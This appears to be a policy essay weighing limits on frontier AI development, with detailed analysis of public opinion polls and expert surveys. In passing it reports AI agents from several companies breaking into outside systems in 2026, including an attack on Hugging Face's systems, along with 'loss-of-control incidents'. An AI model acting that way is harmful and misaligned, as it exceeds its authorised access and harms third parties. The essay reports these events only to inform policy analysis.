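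Customers and courts do give companies a reason to prevent many kinds of harm. These incentives work best when the person harmed is a customer who can leave, or a victim who can prove what happened and collect damages. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents as a customer when they attacked its systems. A company can also do dangerous things with a model it has not sold to anyone, and no court could award adequate damages for a catastrophe that bankrupted the defendant. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of licensing, list uncertainty about causes as one of liability's important limitations.

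Competition limits what a careful company can do alone. Meta could delay one product without giving up its research, but a laboratory that stopped training new models would fall behind its rivals. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed, though OpenAI was still training models at the time. Agreements among companies also carry legal risk. According to Constantin's *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026), plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals now make much the same case against coordination as Zuckerberg. If they win, companies that want to slow down together will need a law to protect them.

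Huang suspects that the companies' real aim is such protection, and that they want relief from existing laws. He is right about one law, since Amodei did ask for a waiver from antitrust rules. But Huang also says the public would lose the protection of holding companies liable for carelessness, and Amodei's November proposals would keep that liability.

Existing law can do more than its critics sometimes suggest. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because no law on AI safety existed. The case for self-regulation assumes that companies will notice dangerous behaviour while it is still easy to correct, and then act on it. The incidents of 2026 show that companies can notice it, though in several cases they did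 so only after their agents had broken into someone else's computers.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a fuller alternative. They argue mainly against non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences to build models, and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies would fail, and that relying on them would leave societies more exposed when they did.

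Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build powerful models has already spread widely. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and even a frontier model costs little for a rich state. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep making such models easier to build, so inspectors would have to watch more and smaller data centres every year, using "increasingly draconian measures". They also argue that limits would leave a few companies supplying models to everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in one of those models could use it against every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Independent safety researchers would also lose the deep access that their work requires.

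They would instead invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against cyberattacks, this means using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives a precedent. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, including a brief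 period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

Much of this criticism concerns rules about who may have powerful AI, so it applies more directly to licensing than to a worldwide halt, which would stop everyone at the same level. The claim about enforcement applies to both. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that hostile states can match the frontier within months. Scher and colleagues treat chips as such a bottleneck. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because training a new frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, but other developers can then reach the same level with fewer, and running a published model takes fewer still. Controls on chips are therefore better suited to delaying a new capability than to stopping its spread.

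Resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires patient work across many agencies, which the US government is bad at, and that briefly restricting access may help defenders. If a new capability spreads within months while hospitals need years to secure their systems, slowing frontier AI development would give the hospitals some of the time they need.

It is less clear that these defences would hold against a superintelligence acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, including open release of models and more competition among developers, might make such a system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. In a keynote published in July as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that treating AI as a normal technology was correct "unless and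 until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026).

The argument that resilience can replace limits thus depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Amodei says that this has begun to happen. Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is a useful test of the hardest part of AI research, but it cannot rule out a rapid acceleration. Much of AI research is engineering whose results a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved quickly at that kind of work.

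### Who would obey

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement. If careful developers obey a limit and reckless ones do not, the limit leaves the most advanced AI to the people least fit to develop it. Even someone who thinks AI is dangerous and wants a halt could oppose one for this reason.

The objection assumes that violators can reach the frontier without help. At present, a criminal group could steal or download a powerful model far more easily than it could assemble thousands of chips, so a limit on lawful developers would also limit what the group could steal. States are a harder case, since some can afford to train their own models in secret. Even so, under the draft treaty a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level. But a secret project will need fewer chips as methods improve. At the historical rate of a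 threefold saving each year, a project that requires 10,000 chips now would require about 120 of the same chips in four years. The objection is therefore weak against a short halt but grows much stronger the longer a halt lasts, unless the authorities can also slow research.

### The danger of a strong enforcer

Kapoor and Narayanan would worry about the powers governments acquired to enforce limits, even if those powers stopped cheating. They argue that serious enforcement would mean restricting published weights and even remote access to capable models, which would require licences. Officials who decide which models a company may release could soon be deciding what research it may share. Later digital technologies will also have dangerous uses, and each one would bring demands for similar powers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the result to be "a permanent expansion of government powers".

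They support this with the history of encryption. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The example shows that governments do overreach when they treat knowledge as a weapon, but also that a democracy can correct the mistake.

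A global authority would be harder to correct than a national government. Voters can replace a government that passes a bad law, but the draft treaty has no end date, and most people living under it would have no vote in either the United States or China, the two countries with a veto over its technical body. That body could also grant exceptions to the training limits, so the two countries might agree to exempt their own projects and forbid everyone else's.

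Supporters can reply that the power to stop a project is narrower than the power to run one. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing any of them, and the mutual veto would make it hard for either side to turn the inspectors against the other. Supporters can also argue that leaving AI unrestricted may concentrate power even more, because a company or state that alone controlled a superintelligence would be far harder to resist than an inspectorate. But this last reply assumes that superintelligence is within reach. Someone who doubts that would see the authority as a permanent police power set up to prevent something that won't happen.

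The danger from the authority would depend largely on how much it had to monitor. Counting large clusters of chips would intrude on few people, since hardly anyone owns $500,000 worth of chips. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, partly to avoid inspecting home computers, but this would give the authority power over what scientists may publish.

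## How firm public support is

Most Americans support limits on AI, but far fewer want development to stop. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, 47% thought they should slow down, and 23% chose another statement or gave no opinion. Advocates of limits could therefore cite the 77% who want a slowdown or a stop, while opponents could point out that 70% did not choose a stop. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also summed up its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

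### The main polls

The polls differ in who paid for them and how they found respondents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than using a panel that anybody can join. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

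Other polls come from organisations with a position on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the appeals of 2023 and 2025, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled people on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported the results. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, published its findings in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

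| Poll | Sample | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four statements on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep safety rules even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for rules |
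| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| Data for Progress, published September 2026, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
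| AI Policy Institute, same poll | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 66% to 21% for standards |

Even polls about superintelligence differ in what they ask. The 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that its development was controversial. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 64% either thought this or would allow it only after somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it. The 64% includes people who would accept the technology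 under certain conditions, so the two figures do not show that opposition fell.

Many respondents also see good reasons both for and against developing superhuman AI. In the 2025 survey, 67% thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, while 66% thought that the risk of losing control was a good reason not to. Their answer to a question about a pause may depend on which reason the pollster has just reminded them of.

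### A ban and its alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's poll is the most useful for judging claims that a majority wants a ban, because it tested the same ban against two alternatives. Each time, respondents had to choose between two stated policies or say they were unsure. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the full wording. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than any that now exist, until research had proved that such systems would be safe. One alternative was no regulation, under which the law would hold only the users of AI responsible for illegal activity. In that comparison, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Majorities of both Republicans (56%) and Democrats (73%) chose the ban.

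The institute then offered mandatory standards, instead of no regulation, as the alternative to the ban. The standards would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons and AI that evades human control. The ban's share fell to 21%, and 66% chose the standards. When the choice was between standards and no regulation, standards won by 78% to 8%.

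Although 63% of respondents preferred the ban to no regulation, only 21% preferred it to standards. At least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation would therefore rather have standards, or are not sure. The institute reads the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban, and the numbers support this. Other surveys that offered a milder option had similar results, with 30% choosing the strictest option in both the Quinnipiac poll and the 2025 question about superhuman AI.

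The wording did make the standards attractive. It described safeguards that would stop AI from evading human control, as if companies already knew how to build them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for a halt, say nobody does. If they are right, a law requiring such safeguards would prevent companies from releasing more powerful systems, much as the ban would. The same respondents agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This conditional ban had almost four times the support that the other ban got when respondents chose between it and standards. However, it covers fewer systems, and the question offered no alternative.

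The published wording of these three pairings contains no arguments, although the institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation together with the counterargument. Respondents did not read that a ban might delay new medicines or that standards might fail, so the poll measures which policy people prefer at first sight, not how likely they are to keep that preference during a campaign.

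A parallel set of questions about local data centres produced the same pattern. When the choice was between no data centres and data centres with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to let them in. When the second option included safeguards, 38% chose to keep them out and 47% to let them in, although the wording of the ban was the same. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency and retraining for workers, but not electricity bills or noise. This suggests either that much of the opposition is to the industry as well as to the buildings, or that many people will accept a project once somebody promises to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a simpler question in February and March 2026 and allowed a neutral answer. Of 1,330 American adults, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral.

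A majority therefore supports a ban when the alternative is to do nothing. That would matter if Congress could not agree on any other measure. But a politician who offers believable safety standards can satisfy most of the people who told a pollster they wanted a ban.

### Rules at home and agreements abroad

Support is weaker for international rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% did not. Domestic standards got 78% to 8%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the international question included arguments for and against, among them that China might continue developing AI without restrictions. It is fairer to compare international standards with domestic proposals that also came with arguments on both sides. National-security testing of advanced models got 59% to 23%, a formal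 safety review before release 65% to 19%, and mandatory testing before release 71% to 13%. Support for international standards was between 4 and 16 points lower.

Part of the gap is partisan. Republicans supported shared standards by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28%, and independents by 60% to 16%. A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found a more even split, 51% to 49%, on coordinating with other countries, though 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

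Two other findings are more favourable to cooperation. In the Gallup survey, 42% wanted the United States to advance its AI technology with a broad group of allies, 19% with its closest allies and 14% alone, but these answers concern whom to build AI with. Respondents to the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey put international scientific organisations among the bodies they most wanted to decide whether and how anyone develops advanced AI. People who trust those organisations might still oppose giving the Chinese government a veto. None of these polls asked about a treaty that would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require.

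The polls also don't settle how much of a lead over China Americans would give up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to AI development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as extremely or very important for government AI policy, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. But Gallup found that 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people evidently want both safety rules and the lead. Opponents of limits argue that they can't have both, and a pollster who told respondents that caution would put China ahead might get a much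 closer result.

### Reasons to discount the numbers

Some people agree with almost any reasonable statement in a poll. Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence, and it probably inflates the highest figures. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question gave no reason to object and did not explain what the switch would be. The 2025 Bryson Gillette survey let people support several approaches to development, and some supported contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

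Acquiescence can't explain the results of forced-choice questions, because respondents can't simply say yes. In a May 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. But pollsters can bias a forced choice too, and few people will choose an option that mentions mistakes. The wording in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is more balanced. In that poll, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. That majority is smaller than in most of the other polls, and probably closer to the support that would remain after both sides had made their case.

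Many people also reject statements against AI that they think go too far, rather than endorsing every warning. When researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of its potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed, and 35.6% agreed that those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it.

Polls by advocacy groups do not show much more support for limits than independent polls, which suggests that sponsors are not producing the results they want. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, found in October 2025 that 76% of 2,000 adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, found 86% in favour of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. The Gallup survey had a partner whose main interest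 is American competitiveness, and still found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules. The Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress both found support for pausing in the sixties, in percentage terms. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found 72% in favour of pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each model.

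Sponsors have more influence over which question becomes the headline. Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban in a single question, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 68% support both. Just Capital combined pausing with slowing, and only half of its 72% were strongly in favour. The AI Policy Institute's data could be reported as "Voters want AI ban, 63% to 17%" or as "Voters reject AI ban, 66% to 21%". To its credit, the institute published both results together.

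The quality of the sample is a separate concern, because the institute used an opt-in online panel and gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks instead of removing them. On one simple question, though, using volunteers seems to have made little difference. YouGov (2026), which also relies on volunteers, found in a late May poll for The Economist that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC, which used a random sample, got 64% four months later.

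### Whether knowledge changes minds

Support could also be shallow because people know little about AI. They know little about the industry. In early October, about three weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). If learning more about AI made people less worried, politicians could reasonably expect demand for limits to fade.

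In 2025, Bryson Gillette scored survey respondents on their knowledge of what AI could already do. Of the high scorers, 71% thought that companies should never develop AI as capable as human experts, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it, compared with 45% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to consider the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI (79%, compared with 48%).

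The test scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test included questions about AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being turned off, so anyone who had read about those dangers scored higher. In the same survey, the pattern reversed when people rated their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people who used AI every day. These groups were also younger and more likely to work in technology, and some of them may have overrated what they knew.

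Other surveys give no sign that using AI removes worry about it. Just Capital found more support for a pause or slowdown among the most frequent users of AI (78%) than in the public as a whole (72%). In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. Users have more to lose from a slowdown, so their support is some evidence that the majority does not depend on people who have never tried AI. None of these comparisons tests whether support would survive a detailed explanation of a slowdown's drawbacks.

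### Changes since 2023

Americans' views of AI have shifted back and forth. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Views changed most among adults aged 18 to 29, where that share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of all adults who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%.

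The demand for regulation has moved less. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) data, 69% of adults thought in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% thought so in March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026, when it was 53%. Most of the public's unease therefore predates the summer's hacking incidents and the executives' calls for a slowdown, which came between the March and September polls.

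Some attitudes to AI can change within weeks. Navigator Research found 42% of Americans favourable to AI and 51% unfavourable in September, then 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October. Republicans accounted for much of the change. Among them, favourable views led unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, trailed by one point in September, and led by 15 points in October, so the September result looks like a temporary dip during a month of alarming news. A campaigner who measured support that month would have overestimated how firm it was.

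The parties may also be moving apart. In the YouGov poll in late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, though two polls by different firms cannot establish that. Party attitudes to AI have changed before. In late 2024, with a Democratic president in office, Rutgers found that Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. If voters take their view of AI partly from whoever is in power, a majority that now includes both parties could shrink once the parties' leaders take opposite sides.

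Democrats and Republicans still agree on the general aim. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. They also gave similar priority to promoting innovation, which helps explain why their shared aims have not led to agreement on a particular rule.

### How much the issue weighs

Even a stable opinion may not affect how people vote if the issue has low salience, meaning that other issues matter more to them. Pollsters can measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without showing them a list, or by having them rank AI against prices, health care and immigration. Most polls about AI do neither. In a Fox News poll, 40% of voters said AI regulation was extremely urgent, but they didn't have to rank it against other issues. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political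 issue, but that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

Questions about which party people trust on AI are an indirect measure of how firm public support is. Navigator Research found that 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. People who don't associate an issue with either party have no obvious way to vote on it. The November midterm elections were a better test of how much voters care about AI than any of these questions.

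People who want limits also worry about different things. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*. A law against superintelligence would address his fear of AI like that in the film, but many voters might be content with a law that paid for retraining, which would address his fear of losing his job.

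Doubts about who would write and apply the rules weaken the coalition further. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An earlier Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share largely steady since 2023. The most popular arrangement in the Gallup survey was for independent experts to test AI systems before release (72%), ahead of testing by the government (48%) or by each company (37%). People who distrust both AI companies and the government may support a limit in general but oppose any particular authority that would enforce it.

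### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 34% in the median country.

British opinion on limits looks much like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations in London, surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). In that survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about stronger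 measures in a poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. As in the United States, a majority (60%) supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, but many more (87%) supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

The best-known figures for the European Union as a whole concern AI at work. In a 2024 survey for the European Commission, 84% of respondents thought that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency, while more than 60% had a positive view of robots and AI there. This is evidence of support for rules on how employers use AI, but not of support for limits on training frontier models, since someone could easily want one without the other.

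In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population. The figure also does not show that Chinese people would oppose a limit on AI, because people can like AI products and still want strict rules for them.

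People may also hide their opinions in surveys about government policy. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured this with list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* In a list experiment, researchers give each person a list of statements and ask how many are true for them, but not which ones. Half the respondents, chosen at random, get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement, without anyone revealing their own answer. More than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

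Questions about AI are less dangerous to answer than questions about the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. It would grow if a pollster asked whether China should slow down a technology its government treats as a national priority, or admit American inspectors. A direct survey that found overwhelming support for the official position on either question would deserve little confidence. Even an accurate survey would be a poor guide to what agreements China might sign, because its leaders do not face competitive elections.

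## What experts agree on

A government that doubts public opinion may turn to experts, but experts differ widely in their knowledge and interests. Academic researchers understand how AI systems work, although many have never worked on a frontier model. AI company staff see new models before the public does, but often own shares in the business that a limit would restrict. Security officials know how states hide weapons programmes, and foreign-policy specialists know which agreements governments tend to sign, but both usually depend on others to tell them what a model can do. Few people can judge both whether a training run is dangerous and whether China would report it honestly.

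### Who answered the surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what the team at University College London believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team gathered names from papers posted to an online repository since 2020 and emailed a random selection. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences.

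Two more surveys cover policy specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned national security practitioners with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign-policy experts to predict the state of AI and its governance in 2035. Brandt and Segal summarise the predictions in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

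| Survey | People invited | Responses | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of AI papers | 4,260 analysed | June–July 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,030 machine-learning researchers | 524 (17%) | September–October 2019 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 350 US security practitioners and experts | 111 (32%) | April–July 2026 |
| Brandt and Segal | Foreign-policy experts, number and selection not stated | 350 | 2026 |

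None of these samples is as good as a random poll of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they invited. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that academics were more likely to reply. Surveys of researchers therefore probably under-represent the company staff whose work a limit would restrict.

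The security survey had a higher response rate but a less neutral sample. Its organisers recruited through their professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing it. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their answers are weak evidence of what the average general or diplomat thinks.

### Broad agreement on the risks

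In 2019, 68% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues already thought AI safety should have higher priority. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Half answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics say that asking for the probability of extinction makes people take the idea more seriously than they otherwise would. That may have raised the figure, though anyone who found the idea absurd could have answered zero.

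O'Donovan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorting the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Answers about alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears, and human disempowerment were counted separately. Adding all of these would bring the total to 12% at most.

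The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about the misinformation she sees every day. The open question measures which risk people think of first, so leaving out a risk doesn't mean they dismiss it. The answers also date from 2024, two years before AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems.

Concern about the automation of AI research is stronger among people close to the frontier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic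 AI researcher, attributes such caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much, and argues that AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed any more.

The security practitioners gave higher numbers, but these are harder to interpret. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. "Outside human control" could mean anything from one escaped agent to the end of human government. Most respondents must have had something milder than catastrophe in mind, because a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

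The survey's best-known result is that 61% judged the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they would accept in exchange for American leadership in AI. That figure covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave concrete answers to both questions. Of those 56, 45% (about 25 people) put the risk above their own limit, and another 16% put it in the same range. The result might be different now. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the summer's loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the answers.

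Experts who disagree about the size of the risk from AI can still agree that faster progress increases it. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel's forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. This is the most direct support for slowing AI progress in any of these studies, but it doesn't identify a rule that would slow it.

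### No agreement on a remedy

The most recent survey to ask researchers about slowing down appeared in November 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Like Quinnipiac's 77%, this figure combines support for slowing down with support for stopping, so it does not show majority support for either one alone.

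In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. About four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, was inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Opinion may have changed since then, but the survey questions differ too much to tell. A person can also oppose maximum speed without wanting the law to slow development.

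Experts agree more on measures that would restrict developers less. Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, but they split over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross. The security practitioners likewise had most confidence in testing and evaluation to prevent catastrophe (79%) and least in international coordination (44%). On the trade-off between speed and safety, 29% of them leaned towards speed, 32% leaned towards safety, and 38% chose a balance.

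The same pattern appears among the 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, who answered that survey's questions on cyber risks. Almost all (93%) wanted some regulatory standard, but 36% preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% preferred sector rules alone, and 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. No option had a majority, so the 93% figure does not show that most of these respondents would choose any particular kind of bill.

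Bans on specific uses had much more support. Among the security practitioners, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56% wanted to forbid lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation. Most (61%) thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. None of these measures would limit the training of a frontier model. The closest survey question was about which AI systems developers should prioritise, and only 10% chose those that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. That shows little enthusiasm for building superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the practitioners would support a ban.

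Foreign-policy experts also disagree about how widely the ability to develop frontier AI will spread, which affects the choice of remedy. In the CFR survey, 46% expected it to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. An agreement among a few governments could cover the frontier in the first case, but would leave out most of the developers that mattered in the second. The respondents considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These are predictions, so they don't show that the respondents would welcome such a deal.

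*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on remedies. The paper predicts that a survey now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

### Researchers and the public compared

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from 2023 British surveys, which allows a rough comparison between researchers worldwide and the British public. Both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed mainly on benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Researchers may understand the benefits better, or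 people who doubt AI may be less likely to make a career of it.

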